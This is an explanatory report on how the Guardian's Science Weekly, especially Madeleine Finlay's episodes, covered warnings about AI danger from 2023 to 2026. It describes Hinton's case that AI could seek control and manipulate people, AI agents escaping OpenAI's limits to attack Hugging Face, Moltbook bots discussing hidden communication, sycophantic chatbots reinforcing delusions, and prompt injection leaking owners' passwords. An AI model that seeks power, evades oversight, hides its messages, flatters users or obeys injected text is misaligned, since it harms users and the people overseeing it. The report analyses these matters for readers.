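# Madeleine Finlay's Science Weekly episodes and the warnings that AI could threaten humanity

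## What were the warnings about AI, and what kind of programme is Science Weekly?

The Guardian's *Science Weekly* is a podcast about science, health and the environment. Despite its name, it comes out twice a week, usually on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Its hosts are Ian Sample, the newspaper's science editor, and Madeleine Finlay. Finlay also began producing the podcast in 2020, according to *Madeleine Finlay*, the author page from her publisher, Walker Books.

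Of the 19 episodes on the Guardian's list for 13 August to 7 October 2026, 17 lasted between 13 and 23 minutes, most between 15 and 20. The exceptions were a live recording of well over an hour and a 39-minute introduction to another Guardian podcast. A typical episode has one host and one guest, sometimes two. Some guests are outside scientists, such as Steve Ramirez of Boston University, who told Finlay how researchers have located memories in rodents' brains. Often the guest is a colleague from the newspaper, such as the science editor, whom Finlay interviewed about creatine, a fitness supplement. Occasionally the hosts discuss three of the week's stories, as they did with the science correspondent Hannah Devlin in an episode from December 2025.

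A quarter of an hour with one guest leaves time to explain a subject and raise a few doubts about it, but hardly enough for a debate between opposing experts. Experts are sharply divided over the dangers of AI, so the choice of guest matters a good deal when an episode has only one.

That division is partly over which dangers deserve attention. An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Present-day harms are damage that AI is already doing or is close to doing, such as false information, energy use, military misuse or injury to users' mental health. The warnings that made headlines in spring 2023 gave very different weight to the two.

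### Three warnings in ten weeks

The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March and usually called the pause letter. The institute is a nonprofit that works on risks from technology. The letter's signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest model behind ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot (a program that converses using a large language model). The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not quickly agree to one.

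The request for a six-month pause was narrower than many people thought. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that it did not want to ban AI research in general or products already on sale. It proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the six months to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors, while lawmakers set up regulators, tracked large pools of computing power and made companies liable for harm.

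The letter gives its reasons as four questions, which move from present-day harms to existential risk, and a reader could sign because of any one of them. Should machines flood information channels with propaganda? Should they take over all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should people build nonhuman minds that might one day replace them? Should people risk losing control of civilisation?

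Early signatories of the call for a pause included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. By early May the total had passed 27,000, and it has since reached 31,810. But The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported that few signatures came from the leading AI laboratories, which would have had to do the pausing.

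The second warning came from Geoffrey Hinton, another of the three Turing laureates, whom reporters often call a "godfather of AI". On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that he had left Google, where he was a vice president and engineering fellow. Hinton, who was 75, told the BBC that his age had played a part in the decision (*AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*). Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* reproduced a post from that day in which Hinton wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, and that the company had acted "very responsibly". In the short term he feared that fake photos, videos and text would leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true. In the longer term he expected automation to upset the job market, and further off still he feared for the survival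 of the species.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". This time the heads of AI laboratories signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, together with Hinton, Bengio and the people who wrote the field's standard textbooks. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatories. No leader from Meta signed, and Fortune (2023) reported that Musk and Wozniak were missing as well. It also reported some unexpected signatories, including the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who said that after watching the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, he still hoped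 it might address one such challenge in time.

The sentence was short by design. Its signatories did not agree on what form the danger would take or what to do about it, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message". The center's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* gives a second reason: people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a plain sentence signed by famous people would make that easier. The drawback was that the statement committed nobody to anything, so an executive could sign it and go on training larger models. It also left out present-day harms, though Hendrycks mentioned misinformation and malicious use in the press release. Critics soon objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from present-day harms.

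### Why Hinton changed his mind

Hinton had spent decades building neural networks, and for most of that time he believed they were less powerful than the brain. Two days after the New York Times article, he gave a talk explaining what had changed. Brown reported on the talk in some detail in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

Hinton first compared the size of AI models with that of the human brain. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, numbers that engineers call weights. The large language models of 2023 had far fewer connections than a human brain, which has roughly 100 trillion, but Hinton estimated that they knew about a thousand times as much as any one person. If he was right, each artificial connection stored far more knowledge than a biological one, and the models were still growing.

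The point Hinton has returned to most often is that digital models can be copied and can share what they learn. In an interview excerpted on *Geoffrey Hinton*, a page of collected quotations, he traces it to his last research at Google. He was trying to design analog language models, which would use much less power, and came to see what digital models could do that analog ones could not. Because a digital model is a list of numbers, thousands of machines can run exactly the same one. Each copy can work through different material and calculate how its weights should change. The machines then pool those changes, so every copy ends up with what all of them learned. Hinton told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people each knew at once whatever any one of them had found out. Brains cannot pool changes this way, so someone who has mastered quantum mechanics can pass it on only by explaining it,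 which Hinton called "a long, painful process".

Copies of a digital model that pool what they learn can take in far more experience than a person could in a lifetime. Hinton compared them to a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and so notices patterns that a doctor who has seen a thousand would miss. He also said "we've got immortality, but it's not for us", because a digital model outlives its hardware when its weights are run on another machine.

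So far the argument is about ability, and much of it is hard to dispute. Developers routinely pool what copies of a large model have learned during training. The "thousand times" claim is less precise because there is no agreed unit of knowledge, and Hinton conceded to the BBC that GPT-4 was still worse than people at reasoning.

Hinton expected capable AI systems to seek control without anyone asking them to. People who give a system a complicated goal will want it to set its own subgoals, and having more control over events usually helps to reach a goal, whatever it is. Cutting a system off from machinery would not give much protection, because a model trained on every novel and all of Machiavelli would have learned a great deal about manipulation and could get people to operate the machinery for it. Limits written in software would not necessarily hold either once a system could write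 and run its own programs.

Unlike the point about copies, this is a prediction about behaviour, and there is more evidence to test it against now than the little there was in 2023. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts an interview that Hinton gave to the Guardian in October 2026, some months after AI agents had escaped OpenAI's limits and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hinton said people used to dismiss rogue agents that communicate with each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened". The incident supports the claim that systems will get round restrictions while pursuing a task, but it does not establish that they could take over. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report, published early that year before the attack, judged that the systems of the day could not cause humanity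 to lose control.

### What became of the warnings

When the extinction statement appeared, two months after the pause letter, Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* noted that no moratorium had followed. The laboratories went on to train systems far stronger than GPT-4. Hinton had not expected a pause. He told the BBC that AI would do more good than harm in the shorter term and that if American developers stopped, "China would just get a big lead". At his talk that week, he said that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it when companies and countries were competing. He had some hope that rivals would cooperate, because a machine takeover would be equally bad for all of them.

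Hinton won a share of the Nobel prize in physics in October 2024, and his estimates of the danger have been widely reported since. In March 2023 he would say only that the end of humanity at the hands of AI was "not inconceivable". Later, in a broadcast interview reported by Fortune, he gave a 10% to 20% chance "that these things will take over", and called the figure a wild guess. News reports often turn this into a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, but people might survive a takeover. That distinction may or may not explain the lower figure in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, an interview by Alpañés (2026), in which Hinton says he is no doomer and puts the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1%. A week earlier, Constantin had given Hinton's figure as 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called that estimate unscientific, and Hinton replied that he was not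 making a specific prediction and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

Other people's estimates are no more certain. At the extremes of Axios's survey, the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the odds at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the third of the Turing laureates, thinks the catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive who signed the extinction statement, told Fortune (2026) that the odds were "not zero" and that anything more exact would be guesswork.

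Hinton's demands have changed more than his estimate of the odds. In an interview on 6 October 2026, summarised in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he argued that developers should have to prove a powerful model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with a new medicine. He also argued that perhaps one or two years remained to prepare, but he still did not think AI could or should stop. A week later he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for models able to hack, and to keep a record of failures. In November Hinton was warning of a disaster comparable to the 1986 nuclear accident, as Kennedy reported in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (2026).

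Some later open letters asked for much more than a pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Unlike the six-month pause, the prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the technology could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement has since gathered more than 134,000 signatures.

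*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published by the institute in March, gives more weight again to harms that people can already see. Its preamble is about a "race to replace" workers, carers and companions, and Bengio and Bannon also signed it. Dawn (2026) reported that the institute's critics in Silicon Valley and the White House call its efforts doomerism that would hand the lead to China. In the autumn, a group of online video makers with more than 300 million subscribers between them launched Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, an appeal for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety pledged to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

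By then, such warnings were reaching far more people. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, his post about the danger drew more than 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compared it with the nearly identical post Jan Leike wrote when he left OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and concluded that the difference was mainly in reach.

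## What did Science Weekly broadcast in 2023, when the warnings were made?

*Science Weekly* broadcast no episode about any of the three warnings while they were in the news. The table lists each warning with the episodes the Guardian released around that time.

| Warning | Episodes around that date |
|---|---|
| Pause letter, dated 22 March | Long Covid (23 March, Sample); donating faeces for transplants (28 March, Finlay); water in glass beads on the moon (30 March, Sample) |
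| Hinton's departure from Google, reported 1 May | Cities and climate change (2 May, Finlay); decoding thoughts from brain scans (4 May, Sample); psychedelic drugs in psychiatry (9 May, Sample) |
| Extinction statement, 30 May | The coming Cop28 climate summit (30 May); food allergies (1 June, Sample); palliative care (6 June, Sample) |

Between 23 March and the end of October, Science Weekly put out 65 episodes, four of them repeats. Three were about AI, and none of those was about the warnings. The count includes at least two episodes for every week, so it is unlikely to be missing any. The five weeks from mid-August included the Guardian's series on the killing of birds of prey and episodes on a new Covid variant, the first African climate summit and Asian hornets.

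One of those three came out on 4 May, three days after the news about Hinton. Sample talked to the neuroscientist Alex Huth, whose team had used brain scans and a decoder trained on a precursor to ChatGPT to recover the gist of a story that someone was hearing, watching or only imagining. They discussed the technology that had alarmed Hinton as a laboratory tool, although the episode did raise the question of mental privacy.

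The programme did cover other large dangers. Over the same seven months it gave at least seven episodes to climate change or extreme heat. On 14 March Finlay asked the science correspondent Linda Geddes whether a fungus could cause the next pandemic, as one does in the television drama *The Last of Us*. The programme also covered speculative subjects at short notice. On 8 June, nine days after the extinction statement, Sample interviewed the chair of Nasa's panel on UFOs about a public meeting the panel had held the week before. An episode on the extinction statement would therefore not have looked out of place. The listings do not explain why there was none.

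They also provide little information about Finlay in particular, because Sample presented most of the episodes in the fortnight after the extinction statement. Finlay's next episode was about the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine.

The Guardian's daily news podcast, *Today in Focus*, covered Hinton's warning as a news story within about a week, in a 9 May episode with the technology journalist Alex Hern. That day's *Science Weekly* was about psychedelic drugs.

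### The year's smaller AI episodes

*Science Weekly* covered ChatGPT before any of the warnings. In The Guardian's *How will ChatGPT transform creative work?* (2023), released on 26 January, Sample asked Prof John Naughton how the chatbot worked and the author Patrick Jackson how it would affect publishing. Microsoft had just announced a multibillion-dollar investment in the technology. Sample also asked where the technology might end up, which could include the dangers that were widely reported two months later, but the episode was mainly about people who write for a living.

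Finlay's first AI episode after the warnings was The Guardian's *Iris scans* (2023), on 29 August. She spoke to Hibaq Farah, a technology reporter at the paper, about Worldcoin, a new cryptocurrency that gave people tokens in return for a scan of their eyes. The company argued that everyone would need to become a "verified human" because software would soon be able to pass for a person online. Hinton's most immediate fear, of convincing fakes, had been similar. Worldcoin also had a more direct link to the warnings, since Sam Altman, one of its founders, had signed the extinction statement as head of OpenAI. The episode's full title included the question of whether the scans were proof of humanity or a "marketing gimmick", and Farah explained the company's motives and how governments had responded.

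On 19 October Finlay met Matthew Nour, a neuroscientist and psychiatrist who studies whether AI can make psychiatric diagnosis more precise. Nour described a new study of patients with schizophrenia and, according to the Guardian, explained how doctors might one day use large language models in the clinic. Finlay returned to AI in medicine two weeks later, the same week that governments met to discuss the dangers of AI.

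### The bright side of the Bletchley Park summit

The first AI summit, which was followed by others in Seoul and Paris, took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre in Buckinghamshire. The British government called it to discuss "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The first stated aim was to reach a shared understanding of the risks from those models, and the next three concerned what countries and companies should do about them. The fifth was to show how developing AI safely would let people use it for good.

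The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had given a speech on AI the week before. Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *BBC Newscast* (2023) quotes his warning that "we must not 'put our heads in the sand'" about the risks. The centre's page is about an episode of the BBC's daily news podcast, whose title turned another phrase from the speech, that AI was nothing to "lose sleep over", into a question. Sunak thought the worst outcomes were serious enough for governments to prepare for but too uncertain for the public to panic about.

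On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most advanced models. Deliberate harm means misuse, and the declaration singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. Unintentional harm includes loss of control, where a system does not do what its makers intended. Hinton had warned about this, and governments now formally acknowledged that it was possible. The declaration does not go as far as the extinction statement, since it neither mentions extinction nor gives odds. It also covers bias, privacy and other present-day harms.

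The Guardian's *Nuclear fusion, new drugs, better batteries* (2023) came out on the second day. Sample joined Finlay "to look on the bright side" and consider what AI could do for science. Prof Mihaela van der Schaar, an expert in machine learning for medicine, told Finlay how she expected AI to change patient care. The episode lasted 18 minutes.

That choice is defensible. The declaration opens with the opportunities, and it names health, science and clean energy among the fields where AI should do good, which is nearly the episode's own list. Applications also make some safety questions concrete. Physics World's *What role should physicists play in AI safety?*, a commentary on the summit, argued that transparency and bias stop being abstract topics once people use an algorithm to design a fusion reactor. An engineer who cannot tell why a model recommends one reactor design has a safety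 problem even without superintelligence, and so does a doctor who cannot tell why a model recommends a treatment.

Still, the benefits were not why the ministers had come. Inviting listeners to look on the bright side also assumes they have been hearing about the risks. They had heard plenty that year from newspapers and news programmes, but *Science Weekly* had given the risks no episode of their own. On the BBC podcast about the same summit, Gina Neff of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy and the mathematician Hannah Fry discussed risks and opportunities together. Finlay and Sample may have touched on the risks too, but the description mentions only "huge benefits".

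The governments at the summit also backed a scientific review of what advanced AI could do and how it might go wrong. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, agreed to lead the review, which grew into the International AI Safety Report.

### Michael Wooldridge's Christmas special

Finlay's episode of 19 December, *Can machines ever be like us?* (The Guardian, 2023), came closer to the subject of the warnings. The guest was Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist who had worked on AI for more than 30 years and was about to give the Royal Institution's Christmas lectures, a televised series for the public. Nicola Davis, a Guardian science correspondent, had interviewed him about how AI would evolve, what makes human intelligence unique and "what really keeps him awake at night", and Finlay then heard from them both.

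The word "really" also appears in the title of an interview published five days earlier, *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?* (Evans, 2023), and the lectures promised "the truth about AI". All three suggest that an expert will replace the popular fear with a better-founded one. The episode description does not include Wooldridge's answers to Davis, but he had been giving his views on the same questions for months.

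He did not play down what had happened in AI. Cape Towner's *You're fired artificial intelligence could be turned into bosses from hell* (2023), reporting on an interview he gave the Guardian that August, quotes him calling 2023 the first year of "mass market, general purpose AI tools", by which he meant ChatGPT. The important words are "general purpose". Unlike a chess program, a chatbot will attempt almost any task that someone can put into words, and anyone could now use one.

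The danger he described in that interview was in the workplace. A company that built such tools into its business could have them read every email an employee sent, give continual feedback and perhaps decide whom to fire. He said early versions already existed, which he found "very, very disturbing". This scenario requires only a language model, access to the company's email and a manager willing to act on the results, all of which were available in 2023. The model would not have to be cleverer than people or have aims of its own.

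He was sceptical of the larger fears. In a special edition of the radio programme *The Life Scientific*, recorded before the lectures, he told the physicist Jim Al-Khalili about his plans for them. According to the BBC's summary, he believed the most common fears about AI were "misplaced", and people too caught up in science-fiction stories about threatening machines may overlook deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio of real people) and false information at elections.

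By "misplaced", Wooldridge may have meant that AI would not threaten humanity, or only that other problems needed the attention more. The point about overlooked harms supports the second reading but not the first, because deepfakes can be an urgent problem whether or not a later system could escape control. It also doesn't clearly distinguish his view from Hinton's, since Hinton worried about fakes too. To answer Hinton, a sceptic would have to show why capable systems would not seek control as a means to other goals, or why people could always stop them.

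Wooldridge also discussed catastrophe in the third lecture, where he considered whether AI in charge of weapons could accidentally start wars and "present a risk to our survival", according to The Open University's *The Royal Institution Xmas Lectures 2023* (2023). This is an existential risk, but a different one from Hinton's. Hinton expected a system to seek power for itself, whereas in the lecture's example people give the system power and it then makes a mistake, which even a fairly stupid system could do. Keeping people in charge of decisions to fire would reduce the danger from weapons without halting the training of AI models, but it would not do much about a system that could persuade those people to do what it wanted.

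The same lecture covered the question in the episode's title, whether a machine can ever truly be like a person, and the Christmas audience was asked how they felt about someone kicking a robot dog. It is a good question because people can wince at the kick without believing that the dog feels it. Chatbots cause the same confusion with words, and from 2024 *Science Weekly* gave much more coverage to people who used them for company.

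## Which dangers of AI did Finlay's episodes take up from 2024 to 2026?

Between May 2024 and August 2026, Finlay presented episodes on two AI summits, chatbot users who lost touch with reality, AI's demand for electricity, AI in war, and a social network for bots. None was about human extinction. Ian Sample presented the episodes that came closest, which covered deceptive AI, a model too good at hacking to release, and bioweapons.

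### Two summits and a Nobel prize

The Guardian released *Election risks, safety summits and Scarlett Johansson* on 30 May 2024, exactly a year after the extinction statement. In the 18-minute episode, Alex Hern, the paper's UK technology editor, told Finlay about the second AI summit, which had just taken place in Seoul, and two other stories.

The Seoul summit had produced a more specific agreement than the Bletchley Declaration. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The promise was a conditional version of the pause that the pause letter had asked for. But the companies set their own limits, and nobody could penalise one that ignored them. Ten countries and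 the European Union also agreed that their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, would work together.

Five weeks before Britain was due to vote, Hern also discussed a report on elections from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI. The institute's researchers had looked at 112 national elections and found signs of AI interference in 19, but no clear evidence that it had moved the results away from what polls predicted. That was some reassurance about one of the most common fears of 2023, at least for the elections held by then.

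The remaining story was about Sky, a ChatGPT voice that reminded people of Scarlett Johansson's AI character in the film *Her*. Johansson said she had turned down an offer to voice the chatbot. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actor, and withdrew it. The episode description mentions Johansson but not Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence and resigned that month, complaining publicly that safety had taken second place to products.

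That October, AI featured in two of the three science Nobels. Hinton shared the physics prize with John Hopfield, and the next day Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind won a share of the chemistry prize. Hinton and Hassabis had both signed the extinction statement. When the physics prize was announced, Hinton told reporters he worried that systems more intelligent than people would eventually take control.

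Finlay discussed the prizes with Sample, Nicola Davis and Hannah Devlin in The Guardian's *All the news and science from the 2024 Nobel prizes* (2024), released on 9 October. The episode's description mentions "recognition for artificial intelligence" but not Hinton or any danger. They may have talked about the warnings, which were part of the day's news, but they had only 23 minutes for all three prizes.

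For the Paris summit, Finlay spoke to Dan Milmo, the Guardian's global technology editor. The Guardian's *DeepSeek, weapons and climate?* (2025) came out on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, so they could discuss the agenda but not the outcome. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model that rivalled the best American ones and seemed to have cost far less to train. With such a small gap between Chinese and American models, the pause that Hinton had never expected looked even less likely. The Guardian listed energy use and fears of "a new AI arms race" among the topics. Finlay also heard from children about their hopes and fears for AI, which they had discussed at their own summit.

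Yoshua Bengio's scientific review, commissioned at Bletchley Park, had been published in full the week before and covered loss of control over AI. The description does not mention it.

Governments decided very little about safety in Paris. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and the British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The French hosts called the meeting an AI Action Summit, whereas the Bletchley meeting had been called an AI Safety Summit. The next summit in the series to coincide with the podcast's schedule was in New Delhi in February 2026. That week, the Guardian released *Science Weekly* episodes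 on three news stories, including one about why humans have chins, and on magnesium supplements.

A week after the Paris episode, Finlay presented one about a warning that closely resembled the pause letter. A group of scientists had called for a halt to research on "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. They thought such microbes would pose an "unprecedented risk" to life on Earth. Sample explained the science, and according to the Guardian the biologist Kate Adamala explained why she had changed her mind about her own research. So the programme could cover a possible catastrophe and a call to stop the research behind it. Mirror life was perhaps an easier subject than AI, because nobody had yet made a mirror microbe and some of the people who might have made one wanted to stop.

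### Company, delusions and thinking

Finlay's longest AI episode of the period, released on 21 September 2024, was a 36-minute recording from the British Science Festival about whether AI would make a good companion. Her guests were Sample, the Sheffield roboticist Tony Prescott and Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute. The Guardian said AI companions might ease young people's mental health problems and isolation in care homes, and also raised the growing role of technology in people's personal lives.

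By the following summer there were reports of chatbot users becoming delusional. In The Guardian's *‘AI psychosis’* (2025), released on 28 August, Finlay interviewed Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, about whether features built into language models could contribute. The most likely one is a tendency to agree. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that support what they already think. If someone tells a chatbot that strangers are sending them coded messages, it may respond with interest and elaborate on the idea, where a friend would object. They return with a stronger version of the idea, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can build on it.

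Morrin and his colleagues had set out the case in a preprint, *Delusions by design?* (2025). They looked for patterns in accounts, mostly from press reports, of more than a dozen people, but did not examine patients. Some believed they had had a spiritual awakening, others that they were talking to a conscious or godlike being, and others that the chatbot loved them. The accounts described delusions but hardly any hallucinations or disordered thinking, which are also common in psychosis, so "AI psychosis" may be the wrong name.

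This evidence suggests that the problem is real, but does not show how common it is or what causes it. Journalists report the most dramatic cases, usually without medical records. Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots by then, and some of them would have become psychotic anyway. A person who is becoming ill may also use a chatbot more, so heavy use could be partly a symptom. The preprint did not settle whether a chatbot could bring on psychosis in somebody with no existing vulnerability, but its proposed safeguards do not depend on the answer. Under one of them, patients would agree with their doctors, while well, on warning signs that the chatbot should respond to.

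A year later, the Guardian used the *Science Weekly* feed to introduce a series by Michael Safi about hundreds of people who believed they had made extraordinary scientific discoveries with chatbots, or that their AI had "awakened".

Finlay also took part in several episodes on how AI affects the thinking of healthy people. On 2 December 2025 she was a guest rather than the host on Sample's episode *Is AI making us stupid?*, with the neuroscientist Sam Gilbert of University College London. The Guardian said the worry was about people's ability to solve difficult problems and think critically. The best-known evidence at the time was an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. Electrodes on the scalp picked up the weakest connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group, and many in that group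 could not quote from the essay they had just written. This fits the idea that they had let the chatbot do the work, but it does not show lasting damage, because weaker connections during a task may only reflect less effort on that task.

In October 2025 Sample told Finlay how AI-generated papers were adding to the problems of scientific publishing. The following March, in The Guardian's *Exercise and brain function, hedgehog hearing, and can AI change our minds?* (2026), the two discussed a study that found biased autocomplete tools could influence users' beliefs. This manipulation is subtler than the kind Hinton described, because the tool only suggests how to finish a sentence and the user may not notice any attempt to persuade.

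### Electricity and datacentres

On 16 July 2024 Finlay asked Hern and the energy correspondent Jillian Ambrose whether the climate could survive AI's "thirst for energy". The Guardian described this demand for energy as a threat to "critical environmental targets". Two weeks earlier Google had reported that its emissions were 48% higher than in 2019, largely because of datacentres and the supply chain behind them, though it still aimed to reach net zero by 2030.

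Google's figure covers only one company. The International Energy Agency later estimated that datacentres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected the amount to roughly double by 2030. AI accounts for only part of that. On those numbers, datacentres are a growing problem for the climate but still a small one compared with transport or heating. They can be a very large problem locally. In Ireland, they used more than a fifth of metered electricity in 2023.

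Finlay's second episode on datacentres, The Guardian's *Everyone hates datacentres. Do we really need them?* (27 August 2026), was about the people who live near them. The global technology reporter Aisha Down told her about the backlash in Britain and elsewhere. Residents objected to noise, ugly buildings and the strain on local resources, while the government was pressing for more datacentres. People can oppose a datacentre whatever they believe about superintelligence, and they can object through the planning system.

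### AI and the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Three days later, in The Guardian's *Does Trump want to wage an AI-powered war?*, the technology journalist Chris Stokel-Walker told Finlay why he thought this was "a dangerous turning point". The American government had reportedly used AI in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in planning the strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Pentagon had also just parted with Anthropic in a dispute over the company's ban on some military uses of its model Claude, and the government had quickly signed a contract with OpenAI.

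The contract dispute is good evidence for at least part of Stokel-Walker's view. If a company's refusal only sends the customer to a competitor, its rules will not restrain an army for long. It was much harder to judge what AI had done in the strikes, because helping to plan an attack could mean summarising reports or choosing whom to kill.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported in November that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, which press reports citing American officials attributed to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.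 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know whether Claude had played any part in that strike. At more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half, even a human making every decision would have little time to find out that a building on the list had become a school.

### The bots that plotted on Moltbook

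Only one of these episodes was about AI systems that seemed to be turning against people. It covered Moltbook, a social network resembling Reddit that opened in late January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, meant it for AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks as well as converse. People could read the posts but were not supposed to write any.

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to its owner's computer, email and messaging apps. An owner who wanted an agent to join sent it a link to a page of instructions. The agent registered, and its software then prompted it every few hours to read what was new and perhaps add something.

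Within days the bots were complaining about their owners, founding a religion and discussing how to talk without humans reading their messages. Some seemed to be planning an uprising. Elon Musk called this the very early stages of the singularity, the imagined moment when AI begins to improve beyond human control. Finlay's episode, *What bots talk about when they think humans aren’t listening*, came out on 12 February. The Guardian described the claims about the singularity as "breathless", and Down joined the episode to explain what Moltbook "tells us about AI, and about us".

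Readers could see the posts but not what had led to them. An agent might have called for revolution unprompted. Its owner might also have told it to, or given it the personality of a rebel. Or the author might have been a person pretending to be a bot.

By the time the episode came out, there was good evidence that people were heavily involved. Researchers at the security company Wiz had found that anyone could access the site's database. The 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. The site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI, and anyone could post as one with a short command. Shaanan Cohney, a cybersecurity lecturer at the University of Melbourne, told the Guardian that somebody had almost certainly instructed the bots to create their religion.

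In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to try to measure how much people influenced the agents. An agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, because its software runs it on a schedule. When its owner intervenes repeatedly, the intervals become irregular. By this test, only a minority of the accounts were clearly running by themselves, and a larger group showed signs of human influence. Li also traced six of the site's most famous developments, including the religion and the hostility to humans, to the accounts that started them, and found that none began with an agent that was clearly acting alone.

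The test can understate people's influence, because an agent could post at perfectly regular times for weeks while playing a villain that its owner invented on the first day. It can also overstate that influence, because an agent's posts would be irregular if its computer was often switched off, even if nobody told it what to write.

Some of the bots probably did produce sinister posts without being asked, but that would be weak evidence that they wanted anything. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, including decades of stories about robot revolts and many complaints about bosses. A model posting on a forum for overworked AI assistants can draw on that writing to predict what text comes next.

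The site posed a more ordinary security risk. Wiz found that the open database contained the keys to the agents' accounts, so an intruder could have posted as any of them. Many of the agents could also access their owners' email and files while reading text from strangers. Language models do not reliably distinguish text to read from instructions to follow, so a malicious post could lead an agent to send its owner's passwords to someone else, whether or not the agent had any views about humanity.

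None of this refutes Hinton's prediction, which was about systems with goals to pursue. Posts about an uprising hardly test it, and the attack on Hugging Face a few months later was a much better test.

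## How did the programme weigh catastrophe against present-day harm, and whom did it invite?

Most of Finlay's guests on AI were her colleagues. From August 2023 to August 2026 she presented at least 11 episodes about AI's dangers or the AI summits, with these guests:

| Occupation | Guests |
|---|---|
| Guardian journalist | Hibaq Farah (Worldcoin); Ian Sample (Bletchley Park summit, AI companions); Nicola Davis (Christmas special); Alex Hern (Seoul summit, energy); Jillian Ambrose (energy); Dan Milmo (Paris summit); Aisha Down (Moltbook, datacentres) |
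| Outside journalist | Chris Stokel-Walker (AI in war) |
| AI or robotics researcher | Mihaela van der Schaar (Bletchley Park summit); Michael Wooldridge (Christmas special); Tony Prescott and Mhairi Aitken (AI companions) |
| Clinician | Hamilton Morrin (delusions) |

Guardian journalists took part in nine of the 11 episodes, and in six they were the only guests, apart from the children in the Paris episode. A reporter who covers AI can summarise the views of several camps in a quarter of an hour. But reporters mostly pass on other people's arguments, so Finlay could not press Hern or Milmo to defend a prediction of their own. Other broadcasters also interview reporters about AI. When Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made headlines in September 2026, PBS News Hour discussed it with Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter.

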